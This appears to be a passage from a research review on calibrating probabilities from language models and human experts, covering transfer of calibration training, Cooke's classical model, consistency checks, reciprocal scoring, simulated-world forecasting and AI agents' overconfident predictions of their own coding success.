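GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two of the summer's leading models, distinguished true hypotheses from false ones fairly well. But their probabilities were so far off that always answering 50% would have earned a better Brier score. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident because their probabilities were too low. The term usually describes forecasts that are too close to 50%, whereas these models were overconfident that the hypotheses were false.

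The models' low probabilities may have reflected realistic base rates that no longer applied once the researchers had balanced the cases. Before balancing, only about 9% of the Tahoe measurements showed a significant effect, and about 10% of the DepMap pairs of gene and cell type were positive. Claude Opus 5 did worst in these two domains, with Brier scores of 0.338 and 0.292. It scored a better 0.202 on GWAS, whose source is a catalogue of mostly positive findings. Base rates are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their discrimination worse.

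Platt scaling, fitted separately in each domain, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's Brier score to 0.206 and Claude Opus 5's to 0.200. Both were then about as well calibrated as the trained models.

Ibis0 is a set of trained versions of Qwen3, an open model. One version states a probability and learns from the reward 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Another version, a classifier, produces a number directly, without writing text, and learns from the logarithmic score. Training improved both versions' calibration and discrimination. A third version, which wrote out its reasoning first, had a Brier score of 0.207, slightly worse than the version that answered immediately.

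A model can reach a good final probability even if it handles evidence poorly along the way. Igoe and colleagues revealed the results one at a time and compared each change in a model's log-odds with the change that the outcomes justified. Untrained Qwen3's changes were about eight times too large. The Ibis0 version that states a probability was close to correct, but the classifier overreacted by a factor of more than two, despite having the best Brier score.

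Calibrated probabilities also helped in choosing experiments. When a formula used the classifier's probabilities to pick the most informative experiment, its first choice yielded 0.155 bits of information (one bit would settle an even yes-or-no question). Models that were asked to name the best experiment themselves gained at most 0.062 bits. Ibis0 did no better than the others at this, so the benefit came from combining its probabilities with the formula.

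### What carried over to a new domain of biology

To test transfer, Igoe and colleagues trained three more classifiers, each on two of the three domains, and tested each on the domain it had not seen. On Tahoe, training on all three domains improved the Brier score from 0.363 to 0.206. Training on only the other two improved it to 0.254, which is 70% of the full gain.

The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of the gain that a model would have kept if it had learned only to answer 50% every time.

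| Domain left out | Untrained | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Share of the gain kept | Share kept by always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 70.0% | 72% |
| DepMap | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 45.6% | 31% |
| GWAS | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 26.3% | 51% |

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score shows that the classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration but at most 10% of the improvement in discrimination. On GWAS, they discriminated slightly worse than the untrained model. Igoe and colleagues conclude that the right probability scale transfers but not the knowledge needed to rank hypotheses.

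The second half of that conclusion is well supported, but the first half is doubtful because half the hypotheses in every domain were true. A classifier that learned this 50% rate from two domains would have the correct average in the third, even if it had learned nothing general about judging its own knowledge. On Tahoe and GWAS, always predicting 50% would have done better than the transferred classifier. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the balanced design may explain the transfer.

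The transferred classifier beat 50% only on DepMap. Untrained Qwen3 already discriminated well there, with an AUROC of 0.745, and training on the other domains corrected its probabilities without damaging that ability. Applying Platt scaling to untrained Qwen3, using known answers from each domain, gave better results than the transferred classifiers on all three domains, with scores of 0.209 on DepMap, 0.245 on Tahoe and 0.240 on GWAS.

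A model that has learned a 50% base rate would do badly on hypotheses as they naturally occur. Suppose it correctly assigns 80% to a hypothesis in a set where half are true. If only 10% of the hypotheses in the set were true, the same evidence would justify only about 31%. Researchers need to test the model in a new domain with a different share of true statements to find out whether anything more than the base rate transfers.

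### Transfer when the share of correct answers changes

Most question sets differ in this way, because a model may get most answers right in one and few in another. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, show how much damage this can do. They used the "True" or "False" method to measure the confidence of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on four question sets. They then fitted a simple correction on one set and applied it to another. The correction replaces each score with the share of correct answers among answers with similar scores.

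The model got 21% of answers right on PopQA and 83% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. A correction fitted on PopQA worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439, because it was fitted to answers that were usually wrong even when the model was confident, which was true only of PopQA. Corrections transferred well between similar sets. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam where the model got 75% right, a correction from MMLU improved the Brier score from 0.359 to 0.187. Of the 12 possible transfers, seven helped and five did harm, and all five harmful transfers involved PopQA.

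Fedorova and colleagues made the corrections more robust by using the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Another model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or took several answers seriously. These answers defined overlapping groups, and the researchers corrected the scores within each group, a method called multicalibration.

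On computer-security questions where an earlier correction had given 70% to 80% confidence, about 75% of the answers were right, so the confidence looked well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 91% otherwise. Corrections based on the reasoning alone improved on the original scores in 11 of the 12 transfers. The exception was again PopQA to MMLU, but this time the Brier score rose only from 0.233 to 0.240. Signs of hesitation seem to predict accuracy more consistently across easy and hard questions than confidence scores do.

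Srey and colleagues tested a different correction, truth anchoring (TAC), in which a small neural network turns any raw confidence measure into a probability. They averaged the results for ten measures on one model. When they fitted and tested the correction on the same kind of questions, calibration error fell by 22 points and AUROC rose by 0.038. When they fitted it on one set of questions and tested it on another, calibration error still fell by 14 points, but AUROC hardly changed. The paper reports an average AUROC gain of 0.0024, but the six such tests in its table average 0.0004. The calibration gains are less impressive than they sound, because many of the raw measures were never meant to be probabilities.

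TAC needed few marked answers to improve calibration. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, eight marked answers reduced the calibration error by 12 points, compared with 17 for the full set. But using so few was risky. On PopQA, a correction based on eight answers lowered AUROC by 0.51, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than correct ones.

### A calibrator for models it has never seen

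Hayes and colleagues tested transfer to new models instead of new subjects. They trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to read a question and an answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. The training data was about 32,000 marked answers from seven models to questions from 20 benchmarks. Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.862 on the same models' answers to new questions, and averaged 0.814 on answers from 13 models not used in training.

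Pinocchio kept most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it was not always well calibrated. On four older and mostly small models, its calibration error was between 21 and 30 points, although its AUROC was still about 0.8. This is probably because these models make more mistakes than the ones Pinocchio learned from, so answers that look equally good are less likely to be right. A correction based on 100 marked answers from each model cut the error to about 6 points.

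This is the reverse of the EDB-Bio result, and what changed in each case can explain both. In EDB-Bio, the share of true hypotheses stayed at 50%, but judging a new domain required new facts about genes and drugs. Pinocchio was tested on familiar kinds of questions, but the share of correct answers varied from model to model. Calibration carries over when the base rate stays similar, and discrimination does when the same clues still separate right answers from wrong ones. Forecasters of an unprecedented event usually know neither the base rate nor which clues to trust.

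The choice of training examples also affects transfer. When Hayes and colleagues trained Pinocchio only on answers from four strong models, its average AUROC on 11 unseen models was 0.649. Adding answers from three weaker models raised the average to 0.814. This also enlarged the training set, so greater variety may not be the only cause.

### CALIBER and the most favorable evidence

CALIBER, a method by Finlay and colleagues, improved both calibration and discrimination on new subjects in some of their tests. It trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and the training compares this estimate with the share of its repeated attempts that succeed. After answering, it gives the probability that this particular answer is right, and the training compares that with the result. The model also earns a reward for each correct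 answer.

Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the models on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. The table shows the results before and after training, using the confidence stated after each answer. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Questions | Calibration error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
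|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | 20.8 → 2.8 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 13.7 → 2.2 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
| GPQA | 41.9 → 9.3 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 24.8 → 2.5 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 27.6 → 8.2 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 29.8 → 11.1 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 72.0 → 29.6 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 88.7 → 39.9 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

A shared base rate cannot explain these gains, because the smaller trained model's accuracy differed between tests. It got 78% of the mathematics problems right, but only 38% of the GPQA questions and 63% of the TriviaQA questions, and its calibration improved on both GPQA and TriviaQA. RLCR, the simpler method, also reduced calibration error outside mathematics in the same experiment, but usually by less. It left the smaller model with a calibration error of 15 points on GPQA and 16 on TriviaQA.

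Discrimination may have transferred better than in EDB-Bio because the task stayed the same. In every subject the model had to judge whether an answer it had just produced was right, and some signs of error, such as wavering between two answers, probably occur in every subject. A model cannot rank hypotheses about unfamiliar genes by such signs alone. But the gains in discrimination were uneven, and the smaller model's AUROC on GPQA did not improve.

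SimpleQA differed most from the training problems, and both models got only about 5% of its answers right. After training, the smaller model was still about 35% confident on average, and its Brier score was 0.163. Stating 5% confidence on every question would have scored better, at 0.048. Training had removed more than half of the calibration error, but the model's stated confidence was still far too high for an overseer to rely on.

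### Training on real forecasts

In most of these experiments, the correct answer already existed when the model gave its probability. Other researchers have applied the same kind of reward to questions about future events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. The model matched the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1 and was much better calibrated.

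In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a model, OpenForecaster, on questions generated automatically from news articles. Training made the model more accurate and better calibrated on later news, and also improved its calibration on general benchmarks unrelated to forecasting.

This is useful evidence that a model can learn something about confidence that applies to more than one type of question. But it tests transfer from forecasting to questions with known answers, while overseers need transfer from questions they can score to unprecedented events.

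### How models compare with people

In both people and models, confidence is easier to change than the ability to tell true from false (discrimination). Feedback on calibration made Stone and Opel's students less overconfident but no better at dating artworks. Platt scaling likewise reduces a model's overconfidence without improving its discrimination. To improve discrimination, the students needed a lecture on art, and the Ibis0 models needed thousands of examples from the relevant domain.

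People and models can also learn a level of confidence in one setting that is wrong in another. Kelly and Mandel's analysts became less confident even where they had already been underconfident. The correction that Fedorova and colleagues fitted on PopQA likewise lowered confidence on MMLU, with a worse result because the two datasets differed so much.

CALIBER's larger model became clearly better at recognizing its own mistakes in science and trivia after training only on mathematics. Its improvement carried over further than people's did in any of the training experiments described earlier. Models also get far more practice, since even Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's intensive programme had only 2,200 questions per person. The comparison is loose, because nobody has given people and models the same training and tests.

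All these tests involve much milder novelty than an unprecedented event. A new benchmark contains hundreds or thousands of questions in a familiar format, and researchers have the answers. If a model is miscalibrated on it, they can mark 100 of the model's answers and use the results to correct its probabilities on the rest, as Hayes and colleagues did. An overseer who asks whether a new type of AI system will turn against its operators has no marked answers to use. The model's probability may then depend heavily on how often the statements in its training questions were true. If half of them were, and the model recognizes no clues, its training reward favors an answer near 50%, even for a disaster that almost never happens.

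## Indirect tests for questions that have not resolved

Before a question resolves, researchers can still test the forecaster indirectly. They can ask other questions from the same field, check whether the forecasts are consistent with one another, compare them with another skilled group's forecasts, or run the test in a simulated world or on past events. Each method measures something related to accuracy on the real question, but that relationship may not hold when the question is unlike any before it.

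### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the "classical model", a method that tests experts on "seed questions" from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon learn them, and the experts don't. In a study of food-borne illness, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). For each seed question and each question of real interest, experts give a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The method has informed decisions about nuclear safety and the long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat.

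The model gives each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly on the seed questions. Informativeness is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and many studies give no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

Suppose two experts, A and B, answer the same ten seed questions. Two of the true values fall outside A's 90% ranges, one above and one below, and six fall outside B's, three above and three below. For each expert, the other values are split evenly around the medians. B's ranges are about half as wide as A's, which makes B roughly twice as informative.

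| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| Weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Statistical accuracy dominates because it can differ between experts by a factor of hundreds, while informativeness rarely differs by more than a few times.

The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the ends of their ranges instead would be a mistake, because it can produce a range that the experts consider very unlikely. For example, if two equally weighted experts gave ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, the result would be 5 to 6.

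Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the model on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seeds. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's seeds, scored the weighted combination on the rest, and averaged the results over many splits. In 42 of the 49 studies, the weighted combination had a better combined score than a simple average of the experts. If the weights made no difference, the chance of a result this lopsided would be less than one in five million.

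The weighted combination's gain came from narrower ranges. Its statistical accuracy averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for the simple average and 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Someone who wanted only good calibration could therefore have weighted all the experts equally. Averaging seems to correct much of the experts' overconfidence, since Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

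Critics of the model worried that differences between experts might be luck, in which case past performance would be a poor basis for weights. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If the differences were luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones, but the real panels differed from them far more than chance could explain. This shows that some experts are consistently better on seed questions, but not that they are better on the questions the study was meant to answer.

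Researchers can rarely check the second point. Colson and Cooke split the seeds in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) because, they note, true out-of-sample validation is seldom possible. The same limit applies to *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether two invasive species of carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, which had not happened before. Its test used seeds and did not directly assess the carp forecast. The weighted combination did somewhat worse on seeds not used to set the weights, but still better than the simple average.

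For a new AI system, seed questions might be about earlier systems' scores on dangerous-capability tests. Good answers would show that an expert knows the field and doesn't give ranges that are too narrow. They would be weaker evidence that the expert can predict whether the new system will behave in a way that no earlier one did. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, participants' accuracy on resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their long-term views, so seed questions may also not show which side to trust in a dispute about such risks.

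### Consistency checks

Probabilities for related events must be consistent with each other, and an examiner can check this without waiting for any outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how badly language models broke each of ten consistency rules, then correlated these measurements with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. A correlation near 1 means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate.

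| Rule | Correlation, questions from forecasting sites | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
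| P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency with the rules for conditional probabilities was the best predictor of accuracy. On the news questions, forecasters that more closely followed the most obvious rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, tended to be less accurate. The study covered few forecasters, so many of these figures are uncertain. More capable models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation.

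*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures a model's inconsistency as the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against it. In one example, a model forecast a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations. It gave a 40.00% probability to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 78.33%.

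If the model will trade at these prices tickets that each pay $1, the gambler can buy the first two for a total of 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents, keeping 3.34 cents. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the gambler collects $1 on one of the first two tickets and pays $1 on the third. Otherwise nobody pays anything, so the gambler keeps the 3.34 cents either way.

Across 15 models, the ranking by guaranteed profit closely matched the ranking by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the stock returns, which would affect their accuracy scores. The least consistent model allowed about 100 times as much guaranteed profit as the most consistent one, but the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant details in a prompt could make a model's forecasts ten times as inconsistent.

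Yang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes reliably. But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used ForecastBench questions to test a GPT-5.1 forecaster that had access to news. When they asked about an event and its opposite separately, the sum of the two probabilities typically differed from 100% by about 20 percentage points.

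Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted a small model's answers to remove the profit a gambler could make from their inconsistencies. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and they were not reliably more accurate. When Yuan and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest consistent set, the Brier score improved by only 2.8%. Asking another language model to reconcile the forecasts made the score 4.0% worse. The best results came from a model they trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast, which removed more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. Inconsistency seems most useful as a sign that two lines of reasoning conflict, so that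 someone can work out which is better.

As in Kadane's example of the rain forecaster, a consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. If one expert gives a new AI system a 1% chance of turning against its operators and a 99% chance of not doing so, and another gives 40% and 60%, both are consistent because each expert's probabilities add up to 100%. Consistency checks can expose a bad set of forecasts about an unprecedented event, but they can't show that any of the probabilities is close to the truth.

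Paleka and colleagues have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers can test whether consistency predicts the accuracy of forecasts made several years ahead.

### Reciprocal scoring

Organizers can also pay forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose dividing people with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team and earns more the closer they come. The organizers can pay them as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question will never resolve.

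Karger and colleagues illustrate the danger with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one forecaster always does careful work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the other two can win only by doing careful work too.

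The scheme rewards truth when forecasters believe that the other team is unbiased and has the same information. Their best guess about the other team's answer is then their best guess about the world. When they expect the other team to be wrong, the two guesses differ. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, forecasters care about both truth and the prize, and their best answer is a weighted average:

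Forecast = (α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

Here α is how much they care about the truth and π is how much they care about matching the others. Someone who believes that pandemics will kill 500 million people, expects the others to say 100 million, and cares three times as much about matching them as about the truth would say 200 million.

The same problem arises with private information. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that nobody does. The finder still has to persuade enough teammates to change the median.

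The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad shows how much a shared error could reduce accuracy. Someone who believed the chance was 30%, but guessed what the superforecasters thought, would have received the best reciprocal score by saying about 2%, and that answer would have worsened their Brier score from 0.49 to 0.96. The problem would be worse if language models were scored against each other, because two copies of the same model could give almost identical forecasts and share every mistake.

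Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about the following weeks, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One could win money for accuracy, another for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third only through a lottery. The first two groups' median forecasts were about equally accurate, and more accurate than the third's. The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people as well as ordinary scoring does on questions where a skilled panel is likely to be roughly right.

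The study doesn't show whether reciprocal scoring produces calibrated ranges. Participants gave five percentiles for each quantity, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse on these than the accuracy group. But the researchers scored each percentile by its squared distance from the outcome. A forecaster does best on that measure by giving the same number for all five percentiles, so it penalizes forecasters who report their uncertainty honestly.

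In a second study, two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under 11 policies and two combinations of policies. They had to assume that the government introduced each policy immediately, so that they would estimate its effect rather than what tends to accompany it. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting policy advice holds up in hindsight. But the payments reward convergence, so it is weak evidence that the estimates were right.

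Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call such measures a "silver standard". They recommend treating these measures as imperfect and trusting them only when they have statistical value, for instance when they predict objective outcomes. This safeguard is sensible for questions that take a few years to resolve, but it can't rule out an error that both teams make only about unprecedented events.

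### Simulated worlds

In a simulated world, researchers can measure true probabilities directly. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on the *Civilization* series in which countries build cities, develop technology and fight wars. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) had the computer play eight games with five civilizations each and paused them at turn 60. They gave 24 language models a written report on each game and asked what would happen by later turns. Then they replayed each game a thousand times from turn 60 with different random numbers. If a civilization passed a given threshold in 300 of those replays, the true probability of its doing so was about 30%.

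This removes most of the luck from the score. If a model forecasts 50% when the true probability is 30%, its penalty is (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04, whatever happens in any one game. Small probabilities also become measurable, because a thousand replays are enough to estimate a 1% chance to within about 0.6 percentage points.

The models forecast events in Freeciv poorly. On events with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, none did better than a formula that used the frequency of similar events in the other games. On rarer events, which had an average probability of 2%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. In a city-building game called Micropolis, the rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

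Some of this overestimation comes from how the researchers grouped the questions. An imperfect forecaster tends to overestimate any set of events chosen for their low true probabilities. In Freeciv, the same models underestimated the more likely events, and their forecasts correlated at only 0.19 with the true probabilities on that set, so the main problem there was poor discrimination between more and less likely events. The researchers also used the lowest available reasoning setting for most models, which may have hurt their forecasts.

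Researchers can also use replays to score conditional forecasts. Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about what happened after turn 60 and asked the same questions again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 points, the models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones.

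To measure causal effects, the researchers change one thing and rerun the simulation. An earlier paper, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, describes giving one civilization a new form of government or 500 extra gold. The later study used a disease simulator in which a vaccine reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models compared predicted infections better than a formula that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, though, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same report, so the report contained enough information for better forecasts than most models made.

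These results matter for real forecasts only if errors in the games also occur outside them. Lee and colleagues found one such error: models gave too little probability to high outcomes both in Freeciv and in records of US measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile about 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time in Freeciv at 150 turns ahead and 82% of the time in the measles records at 20 weeks ahead.

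Models can also make the opposite mistake. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) studied series whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as epidemics, housing bubbles and hyperinflation. More capable models recognized the growth and extended it further, so their long-range forecasts were worse when it ended. One model noted that Brazil's hyperinflation might stabilize, then gave a median forecast about seven million times too high. Scores on yes-or-no questions didn't reveal these errors, because those scores don't depend on how far a forecast misses. The paper found the same pattern in Freeciv at 210 turns ahead, but the later study, which stopped at 150 turns, found that more capable models did better at every horizon.

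The models' ranking in the simulations had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on FutureEval, but only 0.37 with their ranking on ForecastBench. After adjustment for general ability, neither correlation was clearly different from zero, so the simulations may mostly measure general ability.

Alexander argues that even if the real world is harder to forecast than a game, the differences between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might be similar in both. This is plausible but untested. The games also have fixed rules, which the models may have read about during training, and their programmers planned for even the rare events. Lee and colleagues suggest hiding some of the rules, which would come closer to testing forecasts of something new. Simpler artificial worlds, such as those in *ProbabilityBench* (2026), have exactly known probabilities, so they are useful for checking the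 measures of calibration themselves.

### Models with an early training cutoff

A model trained only on text from before a certain date could be tested on later events that surprised people at the time. In *Introducing talkie* (April 2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a 13-billion-parameter model they had trained only on text from before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the model's answers describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

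Levine and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of historical events. This probability fell for events after 1930, most noticeably for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This isn't yet a test of forecasting. The vocabulary of a sentence about a television broadcast from space could lower the sentence's probability, even if the model rated such a broadcast as likely. The researchers plan to develop better tests of how forecasts worsen over longer horizons.

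A model's greater surprise at text about later years may not show that its training cutoff worked. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 and tests it on histories that scholars compiled later. The model's surprise rose for later years, but so did that of other models trained on older text, including one whose training collection contained the test work.

Leakage is also a problem, as it is in backtests of modern models. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for it by asking about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got into the training data. The test works only if the model does well on events before the cutoff, because a weak model might fail on later events even if text about them had leaked.

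Older general-purpose models provide a little evidence about forecasting itself. *FOReCAst* (2025) tested models such as GPT-2, whose training data ended in December 2017, and found no clear decline in performance as events got further from the cutoff. That could mean that forecasting depends little on recent knowledge, or that these models forecast so poorly from the start that their accuracy had little room to fall.

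No published study appears to have measured the calibration of an early-cutoff model on events that were surprising at the time. Such a study would need questions about things that didn't happen as well as things that did. If researchers asked models with a 1930 cutoff only about nuclear weapons, moon landings and other famous surprises, the model that predicted the most change would look best. Questions taken from predictions published before 1931 would be fairer, because the people who made them didn't know which would come true, but they would still leave out events that nobody in 1930 thought to predict.

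## Studies of overseers and of AI advice

Probabilities matter in oversight when people act on them. An engineer told that a code change is 90% likely to work may accept it without reading it. Researchers have studied such probabilities in AI agents that predict their own success, people who read AI answers, and AI models that judge other models' work.

### AI agents' predictions of their own success

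Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested how well three leading models of late 2025 could predict their own success on 100 programming tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. One copy of a model worked on each task for up to about 15 minutes, and other copies of the same model estimated its chance of success. Some of the estimating copies saw only the task and the existing code, while others saw the work in progress or the finished change. The estimating copies could read files but not run tests.

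| Model | Tasks completed | Average prediction after seeing the finished change | AUROC, before the work | AUROC, after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were heavily overconfident. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the predictions barely separated the changes that worked from those that didn't. The copies that saw less did slightly better. That could be chance, but it happened with all three models, and Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one example, the agent tried and failed to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. A copy that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. A copy that saw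 the finished change found its logic sound and gave 82%.

The agents' confidence also changed as they worked. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% halfway and 17% at three-quarters. Its actual success rate was 27%. A calibrated forecaster's average on a fixed set of tasks should hardly change, because new evidence should raise the estimate on some tasks about as much as it lowers it on others. Claude's confidence also fell more on the tasks it completed (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

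Telling the reviewing copies to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the change was correct, gave the best calibration of the methods tried, but raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task. Calibration error fell from 42 points to 30 for GPT and from 37 to 24 for Claude. GPT's confidence fell about as much on changes that worked (11 points) as on changes that failed (12), so the gain was only general caution, like that of Kelly and Mandel's trained analysts. Claude's confidence fell twice as far on failures (16 points) as on successes (8), which would help an overseer, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance (p = 0.09). Applying Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews brought the error down to 1 point. However, those reviews distinguished so poorly between good and bad changes that the corrected predictions have to lie close to 35% for nearly every task, and an overseer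 can't use them to decide which changes to read.

Asking several models did not guard against wrong predictions. Before work began, the three models made the same prediction about success for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the reviewers had to look for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues that also found overconfidence in every model it tested on coding tasks.

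Slight overconfidence about each step of a long task can add up to severe overconfidence about the whole task. Suppose a task succeeds only if all 20 of its independent steps succeed. If an agent estimates a 98% chance of success for each step, its estimates imply a 67% chance for the task. If the true chance is 95% per step, the task has only a 36% chance, so an agent that is overconfident by 3 points about each step is overconfident by 31 points about the task. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), by Salesforce AI Research, gives compounding errors as one reason why calibration methods for single answers fail on agents. Its proposed method predicts success from features of the agent's entire run, and it beat the comparison methods on both calibration and discrimination across eight benchmarks.

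Asking an agent whether its latest step was correct is also awkward, because a long task has many valid routes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore has the agent state, at every step, the probability that the whole task will succeed given everything so far. It warns that a single score for all these probabilities mixes foresight with other things. For example, if long runs usually fail, an agent that lowers its confidence with each step will appear to foresee failure, although counting steps would predict failure equally well.

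Models have become much better at software tasks since Kaddour and colleagues ran their experiment, and this alone could make the models' predictions look better calibrated. A model that predicts a 75% chance of success on every task is overconfident by 40 points if it completes 35% of them. If it later completes 75%, it is perfectly calibrated, even though it still can't predict which tasks it will fail.

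### How people read AI confidence

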